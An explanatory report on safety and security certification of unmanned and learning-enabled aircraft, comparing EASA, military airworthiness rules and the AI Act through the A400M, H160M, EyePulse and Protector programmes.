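# Safety and security assurance for autonomous aircraft in civil and military use

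## Safety, security and the two legal systems for unmanned aircraft

An unmanned aircraft, or drone, is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Either a person on the ground or the aircraft's own software flies it. Some drones are learning-enabled, meaning that at least one onboard function, such as spotting another aircraft in a camera image, relies on behaviour learned from data instead of the programmer-written rules used in older software.

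Before a large drone may fly over a town, an authority has to accept that it is safe enough. A civil regulator, such as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) or the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States, decides this for civil flights. Military flights need approval from a military airworthiness authority, the national body that approves the design and upkeep of military aircraft. A manufacturer that wants to sell one design to both civil and military customers may have to satisfy both authorities. The evidence behind an approval (safety analyses, test flights, development records) is expensive, so it matters which evidence one authority can accept from the other and which the manufacturer has to produce again. That depends on the assumptions behind each piece of evidence.

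### How an authority approves a design

Certification usually ends with a type certificate, an authority's finding that an aircraft design meets its safety requirements. Before that, the applicant and the authority agree on the certification basis, which is the list of requirements for that one design. They also agree on a means of compliance for each requirement, which is the method, test or standard the applicant will use to show that the design meets it. *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems*, a master's thesis from the Technical University of Munich (Capdevila Llompart, 2023), describes the EU system. Part 21 rules govern the procedure, certification specifications contain the detailed technical requirements, and further EASA documents offer acceptable ways to meet them.

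EASA's *Equipment, systems, and installations* (2015), written for drones in the weight and speed range of very light aircraft, contains both a requirement and its means of compliance. The half-page requirement is mainly that a failure likely to kill someone must be extremely improbable and must not result from any single fault. Most of the remaining pages are guidance on how to show this, and an applicant may use another method that also shows compliance.

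Drones came late to this system, and Patchett, Jump and Fisher (2015), in *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems*, described an impasse in which designers wanted clear rules before they built anything, while regulators wanted to examine a finished aircraft before they wrote rules. EASA addressed this impasse with the special condition, a set of requirements for designs that the existing specifications do not fit. Under EASA's *Light Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020), each application must describe in detail where the drone will fly, including the buffers around that space, the neighbouring airspace and the risks on the ground and in the air. The type certificate permits operations only in that context. The approval therefore depends on assumptions about location that may not hold when the same aircraft is used elsewhere.

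### Severity, failure rate and assurance level

The more severe a failure's effects, the rarer it must be. EASA sorts failures into five classes by severity. Failures in the lowest class have no effect on safety, and minor failures reduce it slightly. A major failure significantly reduces safety margins or the remote crew's ability to cope. A hazardous failure may destroy the aircraft but is unlikely to kill anyone. A catastrophic failure is one the analyst expects to kill at least one person.

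Each class then gets a permitted rate, in failures per flight hour, and a development assurance level. The level, from A (strictest) to E (no safety effect), sets how rigorously a team must specify, review and test a function. A project needs both because parts wear out and break at rates that engineers can estimate, while a software mistake takes effect every time the triggering conditions arise. Nobody can test every state of a complex system, as EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510* (2025) acknowledges, so the authority instead examines how rigorously the team developed it.

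The table sets the failure rates and levels for crewed aircraft, from Patchett and colleagues and Capdevila Llompart, beside EASA's two sets for drones.

| Severity | Crewed aircraft | Drones, EASA 2015 | Drones, EASA 2025, SAIL V | Drones, EASA 2025, SAIL VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³, level D | 10⁻³, level D | no formal analysis | no formal analysis |
| Major | 10⁻⁵, level C | 10⁻⁴, level C | 10⁻⁴, level D | 10⁻⁴, level D |
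| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷, level B | 10⁻⁵, level C | 10⁻⁵, level C | 10⁻⁶, level C |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹, level A | 10⁻⁶, level B | 10⁻⁷, level B | 10⁻⁸, level B |

The specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL) is a score for the risk of an operation. According to EASA's *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), each score links a maximum rate of losing control to requirements for the design, the operator and the crew. The top two scores, V and VI, are for flights such as those over a large city near an airport.

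These numbers are less certain than they look. The 2015 figure for catastrophic failures assumes that a drone has about ten distinct ways to fail catastrophically, which would put the total near 10⁻⁵ per hour. When EASA consulted on the 2025 values, it received 106 comments from 12 commenters. Several questioned the strict thresholds, and some complained that they were arbitrary, but the agency kept 10⁻⁸ for SAIL VI. No one can confirm such a rate by flying, because a fleet of 100 drones that each fly 1,000 hours a year would need a thousand years to accumulate 10⁸ hours. The figure is a target for analysis, so an authority that accepts that a drone meets it is relying on that analysis.

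### A lost control link over a town

Suppose a drone is inspecting a power line above a town in a SAIL VI operation when it permanently loses the radio link to its pilot.

Under EASA's *RPAS Command and Control (C2) Datalink* (2016), the applicant first works out how long an interruption the aircraft can safely tolerate. The link counts as lost after that time, and if the system cannot restore it, the pilot no longer controls the aircraft. A drone with no other way to cope then comes down somewhere in the town. In the 2025 document, EASA presumes that a crash inside the planned flight area kills someone unless the applicant can show a mitigation. A fenced landing zone with no bystanders could lower the class to hazardous, but the streets here are full of people, so the failure is catastrophic. The permitted rate is 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, the function needs level B, and no single fault may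 cause the crash.

A single radio link fails that last condition at once, whatever its reliability. So the designer adds a second function: when the link drops, the drone follows a stored route to a safe landing site. Take some invented figures. If the link fails for good once in 10,000 hours and the stored route fails on one occasion in 10,000, then both fail together at

10⁻⁴ per hour × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ per hour,

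which just meets the limit, with nothing left over for errors in the estimates. The new design also eases the burden of development. Where two independent functions must both fail before anyone dies, EASA's guidance allows level C for each of them in place of B.

The multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. They would not be if the systems shared a power supply or flight computer. The stored-route function also sits idle for almost its whole life, so it can fail unnoticed months before anyone needs it. EASA wants designers to avoid pairs of failures in which one stays hidden, and it prefers automatic monitoring to periodic checks by a mechanic.

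### Where a learned function breaks the chain

A drone could choose its own landing site from a camera image, using a neural network trained on photographs of fields and car parks. One obvious requirement is that it never chooses a place with people on it.

In conventional airborne software, an engineer can trace that requirement through the design to particular lines of code and the tests that exercise them. A reviewer can also trace any line back to the reason it exists. A neural network consists of a small amount of ordinary code and perhaps millions of numbers adjusted during training, and no group of those numbers corresponds to "no people". Capdevila Llompart also attributes the difficulty to behaviour that comes from data. The 2025 means of compliance does not cover machine learning and advises applicants who plan to use it to approach EASA early. Regulators and industry are developing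 a substitute for this tracing, called learning assurance, which controls the data, the training and the testing.

A network's error rate can be measured, but a reliable measurement needs many independent trials in realistic conditions. To support the invented figure of one failure in 10,000 occasions with 95 per cent confidence, a team would need about 30,000 trials without a single failure (the rule of thumb is three divided by the rate). Consecutive video frames of the same field would not count as separate trials, because they are not independent. The trials would also have to resemble the conditions of real service, and engineers call the stated range of those conditions the operational design domain. The measured rate gives an authority very little evidence of how the network will perform outside that domain, and a military operator may well fly outside a domain that a civil applicant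 drew up.

Patchett and colleagues proposed instead to isolate the decision-making part of the software and prove its properties mathematically, for example by model checking, which checks every possible execution against a formal requirement. They pointed out that civil certification had never covered the pilot's decisions, which the software has to make once the link fails. Mathematical proof suits software with explicit rules, but for the camera network someone would first have to write "a place with people on it" as a formula over pixels, and nobody has a satisfactory one.

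### Failures and adversaries

Everything so far concerns safety, which is freedom from unacceptable harm caused by failure, error or foreseeable conditions. Security is protection against deliberate harm by people who adapt to the defences. Aviation authorities handle the two in separate processes. EASA's 2015 special condition includes gusts, icing, lightning and bird strikes in its definition of an external event but leaves out sabotage. EASA's 2025 means of compliance leaves out cybersecurity.

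If someone on a roof in the town has a radio jammer, the link no longer fails once in 10,000 hours but whenever that person switches the jammer on. The stored route may fail at the same time if it depends on satellite navigation, which the same person can jam. In general, the chance of a crash is the chance that the link fails multiplied by the chance that the stored route fails *given that the link has failed*. For random faults in well-separated equipment, the second number stays at 10⁻⁴, but an attacker tries to push it towards 1.

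Analysts sometimes estimate the likelihood of an attack. The estimate is a judgement about the attacker's intentions and equipment, and it goes out of date when the attacker learns what the defence is. A security case therefore has to be limited to the claim that the design withstands certain attacks, by an attacker with certain means, as far as anyone knew on a certain date. Unlike a fatigue test on a wing, it has to be repeated as attackers' methods and knowledge change.

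The safety and security processes still share some work. A crash is equally severe whether a failed capacitor or a jammer caused it, so the security assessment normally uses the severity classes from the safety assessment. EASA also requires a safety assessment of any function the security team adds, because the function could create a new hazard. For example, a filter meant to block suspicious commands could wrongly reject the pilot's.

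### Which law applies

The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty behind international civil aviation, does not cover state aircraft, meaning those in military, customs or police service. Each state makes its own rules for them. EU Regulation 2018/1139, the Union's basic law on civil aviation, has a similar but longer list of exclusions, including search and rescue, firefighting and border control. It excludes aircraft "while carrying out" such activities, so which law applies depends on the activity and the public body responsible for it, not on the airframe alone. The same drone could fall under EU law when surveying crops and under national law when patrolling a border. *State Aircraft*, from Croatia's civil aviation agency (CCAA), explains that an aircraft of a type normally under EASA's rules falls under a national ordinance when it performs state duties.

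Member states must still ensure that the excluded flights are carried out with "due regard" to the regulation's safety objectives and, where appropriate, that the aircraft keep a safe distance from other traffic. A state may also choose to apply parts of the civil regulation, including those on airworthiness and unmanned aircraft, to some or all of its state flights. A recital in a text from the Council of the European Union lists gains in safety, interoperability or efficiency as the likely reasons. The state must notify the Commission and EASA of its decision, and can reverse it later.

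Military aviation has no world body comparable to the International Civil Aviation Organization. Britain has its Military Aviation Authority, Germany has the Luftfahrtamt der Bundeswehr, and each American service oversees its own aircraft. Europe has a common set of military airworthiness requirements, but states adopt it voluntarily. In Germany, as Capdevila Llompart notes, the defence procurement office holds the type certificate for a military aircraft, whereas the manufacturer holds it for a civil one.

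A second law, the EU's AI Act of 2024, is relevant when an aircraft uses software that learns. The law firm Osborne Clarke has published the current text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 2(3) excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as their supply or use is exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This wording does not settle how the Act treats a system with both military and civilian uses, which recital 24 addresses. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

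Under the part of the recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, anyone who puts a military system to civilian use should ensure that it complies with the Act, unless it already does. According to the passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, systems supplied for both military and civilian purposes from the start fall within the Act and their provider should comply, but the armed forces' use of them remains outside it. The Act therefore adds legal duties when a landing-site network moves from a military drone to a civil one, but not when it moves from a civil drone to exclusively military use.

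Only a few of the AI Act's articles apply directly to unmanned aircraft, which are among the products covered by Section B of its first annex. According to recital 44 of the amending law, in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts detailed rules under Regulation 2018/1139. Civil applicants will therefore encounter these requirements through aviation law and deal with the aviation authorities. The German occupational safety commission, KAN, reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the rules for AI in products do not apply until 2 August 2028.

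The legal boundary may matter less in practice than on paper. The Atlantic Council's *Second order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) argues that military exclusions are porous at best for technology with both civil and military uses, partly because civil rules shape the market that defence ministries buy from. The paper is concerned with harm to defence, but a drone manufacturer can also benefit if civil rules push it to keep good records of its training data, because it will have them when a military customer asks.

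### Airworthiness and qualification

Airworthiness is the fitness of an aircraft's design and condition for safe flight, and both civil and military authorities require it to be demonstrated. Military customers also require qualification, a demonstration that the aircraft performs its mission as the contract specifies. A reconnaissance drone whose camera cannot distinguish a truck from a tank may be airworthy but fail qualification. Engineers in civil aviation also use "qualification" for environmental tests of equipment, such as exposure to strong radio fields, but here it has only the military sense.

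According to Capdevila Llompart, older programmes such as the Eurofighter Typhoon often mixed the two sets of requirements. The newer approach has up to three stages: civil certification for flight in civil airspace, military certification with additional requirements for military operations, and then qualification. Keeping them separate makes reuse easier, because a civil authority can accept the airworthiness file without considering the tank. Some functions are hard to separate this way. For example, a control link's resistance to jamming is a contract requirement, but it also affects the safety of people on the ground when the aircraft flies over a town.

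Military authorities may also accept more risk. Capdevila Llompart gives a limit of 10⁻⁸ for the worst failures in military aircraft, compared with 10⁻⁹ in civil aircraft, and attributes the difference to the priority of the mission. The same source gives an objective of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour for the whole aircraft in a standard phase of military operations. Comparisons between approvals need to account for whether a limit covers the whole aircraft or one kind of failure, because the two limits can differ by a factor of ten or a hundred and still represent the same level of safety.

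### Borrowing evidence

EASA already has rules for using evidence from one civil drone to support another. Its 2025 means of compliance lets an applicant cite the good service record of similar equipment when addressing major failures. The applicant must own the data or, if EASA accepts it, have an agreement with the owner, and must show that both the design and the operating conditions are closely similar.

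If a drone has ten thousand military flight hours, the air force probably owns the records and may have classified them. If the drone flew those hours above empty ranges in airspace closed to other traffic, the records show how often its motor fails but very little about how it behaves near a busy airport. Civil flight records give a military authority a lot of information about wear but almost none about flight under jamming. Operating conditions matter even more for learned functions, because they determine what the test results mean. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) has a section on military systems that must comply with both civil and defence rules, and it treats the civil and military operational design domains as distinct.

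## The A400M and H160M: a civil certificate with a military one on top

In Europe, the main way to certify one design for both civil and military use is for EASA to certify a civil version first. A military authority then accepts that certificate and adds requirements for whatever the civil rules leave out. The Airbus A400M transport and H160M helicopter are two examples. Both carry pilots, but drone manufacturers now hope to follow the same sequence, and the French manufacturer Daher has already flown a demonstrator.

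### The A400M: civil approval first

The A400M is a four-engined military transport that can also refuel other aircraft in flight. OCCAR, which manages joint arms programmes for European governments, awarded Airbus the contract in 2003 on behalf of Belgium, France, Germany, Luxembourg, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom. A military aircraft needs no civil certificate, but Airbus designed the A400M to civil standards from the start. It was the first large military transport designed this way, according to Airbus Defence & Space's *Airbus Military A400M receives full civil type certificate from EASA* (2013).

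The civil approval came in stages. According to EASA's *The Agency grants initial type certificate to Airbus Military for the A400M*, the engine had held its own type certificate since May 2011 and the propellers since March 2012. A restricted certificate for the whole aircraft followed in April 2012. In March 2013 EASA replaced it with a full certificate, after more than 300 hours of flights to test the aircraft's functions and reliability. The full certificate covered the civil configuration, which was to be the baseline for the military version.

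The seven nations then had to agree on the military part of the certification, which they did through a joint Certification and Qualification Committee. Capdevila Llompart compares the committee's structure to EASA's. Thomas reports in *A400M recommended for military certification* that an engineer from the DGA, the French armaments directorate, chaired the committee, and that it had 15 working groups on subjects such as avionics and electronic warfare. The committee recognised the EASA certificate and combined it with military requirements for the complete aircraft, including tactical flying and air refuelling.

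The committee could only recommend, so a national authority had to issue the certificate. Defaiya's *Airbus Military A400M Receives OCCAR Type Acceptance* (2013) dates the approval of a common military basis to 19 July 2013. The DGA issued the military type certificate five days later, according to *A400M overcomes last hurdles*, a report from EATC, the joint European air transport command. OCCAR accepted the aircraft soon afterwards, at an initial standard that left some military capabilities for later. Airbus was already working on the military clearance when it received the full civil certificate, so the four months between the two certificates understate the military effort.

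Qualification ran alongside certification, and the two shared tests where possible. For example, a measured take-off distance can help show that an aircraft meets both a safety requirement and a contractual commitment.

The sequence did not remove all the difficult negotiations. The A400M's unconventional features led to many military certification review items, documents in which the authority and the manufacturer settle a point that the standard rules do not cover. One item, F-06, brought in the American military system-safety standard MIL-STD-882D, because EASA's requirements had to suit an aircraft on military operations. Capdevila Llompart reproduces a matrix of severities and failure rates for such operations. Each combination falls into one of four categories: acceptable on any flight, acceptable only on military operations, acceptable only with the authority's exceptional approval,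 or unacceptable on any flight. The same failure rate can therefore be acceptable on a military mission but unacceptable when the aircraft flies as a civil one.

Some flights fall outside both certificates. At a European Defence Agency conference in October 2025, Airbus engineers described a manual for repairing battle damage and a list of the systems that an A400M needs to escape from a war zone. The list assumes no more than two flights and six flight hours, and Airbus accepts smaller safety margins because the exposure is so short. A crew that has lost two audio units may leave, because losing another would cut off all communications, which is no worse than a major failure. If one landing-gear leg will not lock down, Airbus advises against leaving, because the gear could collapse during take-off if a second leg on the same side were also unlocked.

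The repair manual needs no airworthiness approval. The seven-nation committee does not approve the list either, although each nation's authorities must endorse its use. An aircraft that has flown this way may no longer match its certified design, so someone has to restore it to that design before it flies as a civil aircraft again.

### How the A400M's software was divided

Capdevila Llompart sets out the certification basis for the A400M's software in the same phases as the rest of the aircraft. The EASA phase covers the civil aircraft and its provisions for military systems, which are the connections and space built in for equipment added later. The military phase covers the complete configuration under military operating conditions. Qualification covers whether the software delivers the promised capability. Because the civil and military phases are divided by the aircraft's configuration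 and use, one onboard computer can have functions in both.

A shared development standard makes this division easier to manage. Military programmes used to have their own software standards, such as MIL-STD-498, because they were thought to have different needs for mission success. Capdevila Llompart lists the A400M among the military aircraft that must now comply with DO-178C, the civil standard for airborne software. Evidence under DO-178C consists largely of plans, reviews, traced requirements and test results that a team produces as it writes the code. Reconstructing those records years later is slow and expensive. If they already exist for the military functions, a civil authority can at least examine them.

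It may still ask for more, and so may a military authority looking at civil software. The mission can change how severe the worst effect of a failure is, and therefore which development assurance level the software needs. Suppose a height-measuring function only helps the crew on a civil flight, where a wrong reading counts as a major failure and level C is enough. If a military crew relies on the same function to fly low over hills at night, a wrong reading could kill everyone on board, and the function may need level A. The code is identical, but the level C records lack some of the tests and independent checks that level A requires.

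### Which authority examines which equipment

For later projects, EASA has a more general way to separate civil from military certification. *EASA's options for State&Military aircraft airworthiness*, by its senior military adviser, Hadou (2023), sorts equipment by its purpose and by its state during civil flights.

| Category | Equipment | During civil flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | civil only | in use |
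| 2.1 | civil and military | in use, military functions off |
| 2.2 | civil and military | in use, military functions on |
| 3.1 | military only | on board, not activated |
| 3.2 | military only | on board, activated |
| 3.3 | military only | not on board |

Civil-only equipment is the simplest case for EASA, and equipment that stays on the ground during civil flights is the simplest for the military authority. Equipment in the categories between these two can affect the safety of a civil flight. Equipment in category 3.1 may still have electrical power or hydraulic pressure, as Hadou points out, so it could start a fire or leak even when nobody is using it.

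The two authorities therefore need a written agreement. Hadou says it should settle the scope of each certification and provide for openness about each authority's activities. It should also cover matters that arise after delivery: who collects defect reports, who issues mandatory corrections, how production works, and whether civil and military operators may share spare parts. A part that has spent a year on a military aircraft can return to a civil one only if its maintenance records meet the civil rules.

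### The H160M: confidence in the other authority's data

France has such an agreement for the H160M, the military version of Airbus's civil H160 helicopter, which the French forces call the Guépard. EASA's *A new step in a long lasting and fruitful cooperation* (2026) announced that the agency and the DGA had signed it in Paris on 14 January 2026. It builds on a general cooperation arrangement from 2017. A 2013 presidential decree made the DGA the competent authority for the design and production of French state aircraft.

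The arrangement describes what each authority is responsible for. Each recognises the other's airworthiness environment and applies "mutual confidence in data produced and sent by each authority". On its plain wording, this allows the DGA and EASA to build on each other's findings without repeating the work behind them. The confidence covers data that an authority has produced and sent, not everything in the manufacturer's files.

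The two authorities also agreed on how to work together once the helicopter is in service. If a military crew finds a crack in a part shared with the civil H160, the DGA may learn of it first, but civil operators need to know too. EASA's conditions for this kind of support are that it is appropriate, that the organisations involved have clear responsibilities, and that member states keep their sovereignty. The public announcement does not assign individual systems to either authority or explain what happens if one doubts the other's data.

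### Military rules in a civil format

Authorities can recognise each other's work more easily if they organise it the same way. The European Military Airworthiness Requirements (EMARs) give military authorities a version of the EU's civil rules. The European Defence Agency's *EMAR 21* (2025) covers certification and closely follows the civil Part 21, including its paragraph numbers. Requirements with no civil equivalent have an M in their number. Other EMARs cover maintenance companies, mechanics' licences, training and the management of aircraft in service.

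EMAR 21 also allows a sequence like the A400M's. Its references to certificates mean military ones, "although credit can be taken from any prior Civil Certificate" from a recognised civil authority. The British certification manual, the MAA's *MMAC Issue 3*, similarly has a chapter on claiming credit for another regulator's assurance.

The military text lags behind the civil one. For the 2025 edition, the drafters considered civil amendments only up to April 2021. The EMARs also contain little on drones so far. At the October 2025 conference, the European Defence Agency reported work on extending EMAR 21 to drones and on three new sets of rules for keeping them airworthy in service.

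Approval is still slow with a shared format. At the same conference, General Atomics Aeronautical Systems, an American drone manufacturer, described seeking a maintenance approval under the French version of the EMARs and advised other companies to allow about 21 to 31 months. That included four to six months to compare existing procedures with the French rules and six to eight months to write the required manual. The company had to settle early on that the ground control station, which the pilot uses to fly the drone, did not count as part of the aircraft and fell outside the approval.

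### A list of criteria for choosing between standards

The EMARs govern procedure. For technical content, European military authorities use the European Defence Agency's *European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (EMACC, 2018). This handbook lists general criteria and refers to the detailed civil and military standards that could satisfy each one. The 2018 edition aligned all its criteria with the American handbook MIL-HDBK-516C.

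Such a list is useful because military certification starts from a different place. The European Defence Agency's *European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria (EMACC) Guidebook* (2014) explains that a civil aircraft's category determines its certification basis, whereas a military authority builds a new basis for each type from its design, roles and missions. The guidebook divides this into five steps:

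1. Describe the aircraft, its missions and the safety objective.
2. Go through every criterion, and give a reason for each one that does not apply.
3. Choose a detailed standard for each remaining criterion, or write a new one.
4. Check that the chosen standards do not contradict each other.
5. Approve the result.

In the third step, the authority normally picks one primary code as the default. For an airliner that becomes a military transport, this could be CS-25, EASA's specification for large aeroplanes. The completed list shows roughly how much of the civil evidence can be reused. Where the civil standard remains in place and the military use does not undermine it, the existing evidence should still count. Where another standard replaces it, the manufacturer has to show compliance again or argue that the old evidence is equivalent.

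The guidebook works through an example of converting the CN-235, a twin-engined transport, into a maritime patrol aircraft with a search radar and torpedoes. One criterion requires the airframe to protect people in a crash landing. The civil clauses would be the default, but the guidebook considers a British military standard more appropriate because the modified aircraft will not carry civil passengers. It also considers the British standard for metal fatigue, but that standard requires much the same information as the civil one, so switching may make little difference. The choice matters more for fire tests on cabin materials, because using a test method other than the civil one can invalidate the results or force a discussion with the authority.

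Step four is difficult because each code has a level of safety built into it, often unstated, and CS-25's is stricter than that of CS-23, the specification for smaller aeroplanes. An authority that combines clauses from both could end up with an aircraft that complies with every clause but misses the overall safety objective. The guidebook gives no formula for this check and leaves it to experienced specialists.

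Drones can go through the same five steps. Criteria for life support do not apply because nobody is on board, and the primary code may be STANAG 4671, a NATO airworthiness standard for fixed-wing drones. In the guidebook's example, an operator adds a video camera that has no role in flight, and the manufacturer has to show that it does not interfere with the equipment used for flight.

### American military versions of civil aircraft

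The American handbook, NPFC's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2014), has a similar purpose. It covers crewed and unmanned aircraft, and each military service's airworthiness authority uses it to define the certification basis for a particular design. It is guidance only, and nobody may cite it as a requirement.

When a US armed service buys a military version of a civil aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) often certifies much of the military version too. For example, Boeing developed the KC-46 tanker from its 767 airliner. The FAA approved the modified airliner in 2017 by amending the existing type certificate. In 2018 it approved the refuelling and mission equipment through a supplemental type certificate, which covers a major change to a certified design. The Air Force then certified the military aircraft.

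This resembles the A400M's sequence, with two differences. The tanker programme had a record of wear and defects from the 767's decades of airline service, as well as a certificate, whereas the A400M had no civil fleet to learn from. The FAA's approval also covered the tanker's refuelling equipment, while the A400M's refuelling role was part of the military phase. EASA's 2023 categories allow for something similar to the FAA's approval, since they include military equipment that is active during civil flights.

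### EyePulse: a civil aeroplane without its pilot

Daher is trying to apply this approach to drones. Its EyePulse, a demonstrator for a medium-altitude, long-endurance drone, uses the airframe of the TBM, a single-engined civil aeroplane of which Daher has built more than 1,300. Robin (2025), Daher's head of aircraft design, reports in *Responding to Europe's defense challenges through dual use* that EyePulse flew for senior DGA officials on 27 November 2025, after four months of actual work.

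Robin writes that the compliance work can "largely rely" on mature processes and existing authorisations, but gives no percentage. The claim comes from the manufacturer and covers several kinds of reuse. Structural and aerodynamic requirements are similar for the aeroplane and the drone. Daher's approvals as a design and production organisation let it authorise some test flights itself and build both versions on one line. Robin thinks the production system probably does the most to shorten the programme. If so, more of the time saved comes from the company's approvals and factory than from reusing proof that the design is safe.

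The structural evidence depends on how the aircraft flies. A TBM cruises high and fast, while a surveillance drone may circle for hours at low speed and low altitude, where the air is often rougher. A fatigue analysis based on the TBM's flights therefore does not establish how long the wing will last on the drone. Robin also discusses longer wings with electric flight controls as a technology that would suit both civil and military aircraft. Longer wings vibrate differently and need active control, so part of the TBM's structural evidence would not apply to a drone with them.

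Removing the pilot has a larger effect. The TBM's HomeSafe function lands the aeroplane automatically if the pilot becomes incapacitated. Daher is keeping it but redesigning it for what Robin calls a "system first" aircraft, in which the machine decides what to do when something unexpected happens. Some invented figures show why the civil evidence is not enough. Suppose a pilot becomes incapacitated once in a million flight hours, and the automatic landing fails once in a thousand attempts. Crashes from that combination then occur at a rate of

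10⁻⁶ per hour × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

On the drone, the function has to deal with every event that a pilot would otherwise have handled. If one occurs every thousand hours, the rate becomes

10⁻³ per hour × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per hour.

The function is as reliable as before, but crashes are a thousand times more frequent. If each crash could kill someone on the ground, the crash rate is ten times EASA's 2025 limit for a SAIL V operation. The function needs a lower failure rate, and possibly a stricter development assurance level, before it can take over the pilot's job.

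Similar assumptions appear throughout the civil safety assessment. An analyst may class an engine fire as survivable partly because the pilot will see a warning and cut off the fuel. On a drone, a remote pilot can do this only while the radio link works. Daher would have to find every place where the TBM's assessment relies on someone in the cockpit and replace that person with a function, a link or a restriction on where the drone may fly. The amount of paperwork that carries over is a poor guide to the remaining work, because a single sentence about what the pilot does can lead to a new development project, even though the much longer engine file may be almost fully reusable.

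### EASA's plans for dual-use certification

EASA now wants to extend the sequence to more aircraft. Its *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Addendum to Volume I* (2025), which keeps the 2023–2025 safety plan in force until the end of 2026, adds dual-use certification to the section on civil-military cooperation. It cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the resulting growth in military flying as the reason. Manufacturers backed by a member state already apply to EASA under the principle "as civil as possible, as military as needed". The addendum applies this principle to all dual-use and civil-derived state and military aircraft of European design, explicitly including drones.

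EASA intends to develop the principle in its own processes and compliance guidance, and may consider changing the regulations. Its stated aim is a single regulatory and certification process among member states that includes state and military aircraft, which goes well beyond the arrangement for one French helicopter. The plan is much less specific about how to achieve this. The actions listed under the section concern military flights near civil traffic over the high seas, air traffic management and flight at very high altitudes, and none concerns certification. EASA expected to complete a full revision of the plan towards the end of 2026, for use from 2027.

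Military authorities may not want everything that EASA offers. Hadou presented a survey of organisations in civil-military cooperation, with at most five respondents to any question. Four of the five found EASA's involvement in programmes beneficial, and all five objected to duplicated tasks. Four wanted a dedicated framework for civil-military products, with a safety target set for military operations. But all four who answered on the "opt-in", which lets a state place its own aircraft under the EU's civil rules, rejected it as a general solution for the military, citing sovereignty. They would consider it for operations very similar to civil ones. The sample is tiny, but the answers help to explain why the H160M has a negotiated arrangement that leaves the DGA's authority intact.

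### When the military design comes first

Getting the civil certificate first works well partly because civil limits are usually stricter. A part that meets the civil limit for catastrophic failures also meets the military one, if the conditions are the same. The military authority can then concentrate on what differs, such as weapons, low flying and rough airfields. A part shown to meet only the military limit needs better evidence or a new design to meet the civil one.

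The content of the military file is another obstacle. Its certification basis was written for one aircraft and its missions, so a civil authority has to work out which civil requirements each piece of evidence supports. On older programmes such as the Eurofighter, somebody would first have to separate the safety requirements from the performance ones. The evidence may also be classified or missing. The military airworthiness authority of the United Arab Emirates told the October 2025 conference that its decision on whether to bring an older military aircraft into its EMAR-based system depends partly on the available documentation and on the cooperation of the authority that originally certified the aircraft.

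The order of the certificates matters less than the rules the designers worked to. The CN-235 received its Spanish military certificate on 19 November 1986, two weeks before its American civil one, but the design also had to meet the American civil code for large aeroplanes, so the evidence was ready for a civil authority. The United Arab Emirates is now certifying the Calidus Bader, a light attack aircraft, against the civil code for small aeroplanes, with military review items added. Nobody has shown that a civil regulator would accept the resulting evidence, but a regulator would at least recognise the requirements. A drone manufacturer with a military customer and hopes of civil sales could also work to a civil code and keep its development records in the civil format from the start.

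The law also favours the civil-first order. EU Regulation 2018/1139 leaves aircraft that have served in the armed forces to national rules, unless EASA has adopted a design standard for the type. The FAA gives more credit for military acceptance. It can issue a restricted type certificate for a design that the armed forces have accepted and that was later modified for a special purpose, such as firefighting. But these aircraft may not fly over densely populated areas without special permission.

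## The Protector drone: a military certificate for flight over towns

On 29 April 2025, Britain's Military Aviation Authority issued a Military Type Certificate that allows the Royal Air Force's Protector drone to fly without geographic restriction, including over towns. The approval is based on a NATO airworthiness standard adapted from a civil code, and no civil regulator had to certify the design first.

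Protector is the British version of the MQ-9B, a propeller-driven surveillance drone made by General Atomics Aeronautical Systems (GA-ASI). The company developed it from its MQ-9A Reaper, which the Royal Air Force had flown for years on operations overseas.

### Eleven years of work

GA-ASI had been aiming for the certificate since design began in January 2014, according to its *UK Certifies Protector As First of Its Kind Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2025). The company puts the cost at more than $500 million over 11 years, which paid for three flight-test aircraft and over 140,000 pages of technical data. Jennings (2025), in *Protector receives Military Type Certification ahead of entry into UK service*, repeats the company's figures without a separate estimate.

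The expected certification date slipped twice in public. At the 2019 Paris Air Show, company executives expected the certificate in the summer of 2023 (Sprenger, 2019, *US drone maker senses a leg up in Europe*). In November 2023, the Ministry of Defence told Janes (2023) that it hoped for a certificate in 2024. The ministry could not put the drone into service without one, because the British rule *RA5810 Issue 8* requires new military types to be certified first.

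The certificate belongs to the ministry. Its holder is Group Captain Neil Venables, the officer responsible for the type's airworthiness at the defence procurement organisation. GA-ASI produced the supporting evidence, so any other country that wants to examine the basis for the British certificate has to deal with both the ministry and the company.

Military drones normally have to stay in protected corridors when they fly over land because their designers traditionally gave little thought to fail-safe propulsion or collision avoidance, as Sprenger (2025) explains in *General Atomics touts UK breakthrough in drone airspace integration*. A corridor protects people by keeping the aircraft away from them. Without one, people's safety depends on how rarely the aircraft crashes, which is the main subject of the NATO standard.

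### A code for small aeroplanes without the pilot

NATO's *STANAG 4671* applies mainly to fixed-wing military drones between 150 and 20,000 kg that will regularly share airspace with other traffic. (Lighter drones have a separate standard, STANAG 4703.) Its drafters started from CS-23, EASA's specification for small aeroplanes, and added material from several earlier drone rules, including those of the Italian and Australian civil authorities and the British defence ministry. The scope of a later edition, reproduced by GlobalSpec, explains that the standard starts from civil codes because they represent the minimum for flight among other traffic with few or no restrictions, and because many military drones fly much like light aircraft.

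The drafters also kept the civil paragraph numbers, so the drone version of the CS-23 rule on fuel pumps has the same number as the original. Paragraphs that make no sense without people on board, such as those on oxygen masks, are marked "not applicable", and new paragraphs have a U in front of the number. This makes it fairly easy to see which parts of a drone's file address a civil requirement.

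Britain certified Protector against Edition 2. The details below are from Edition 1, which already had the structure described here.

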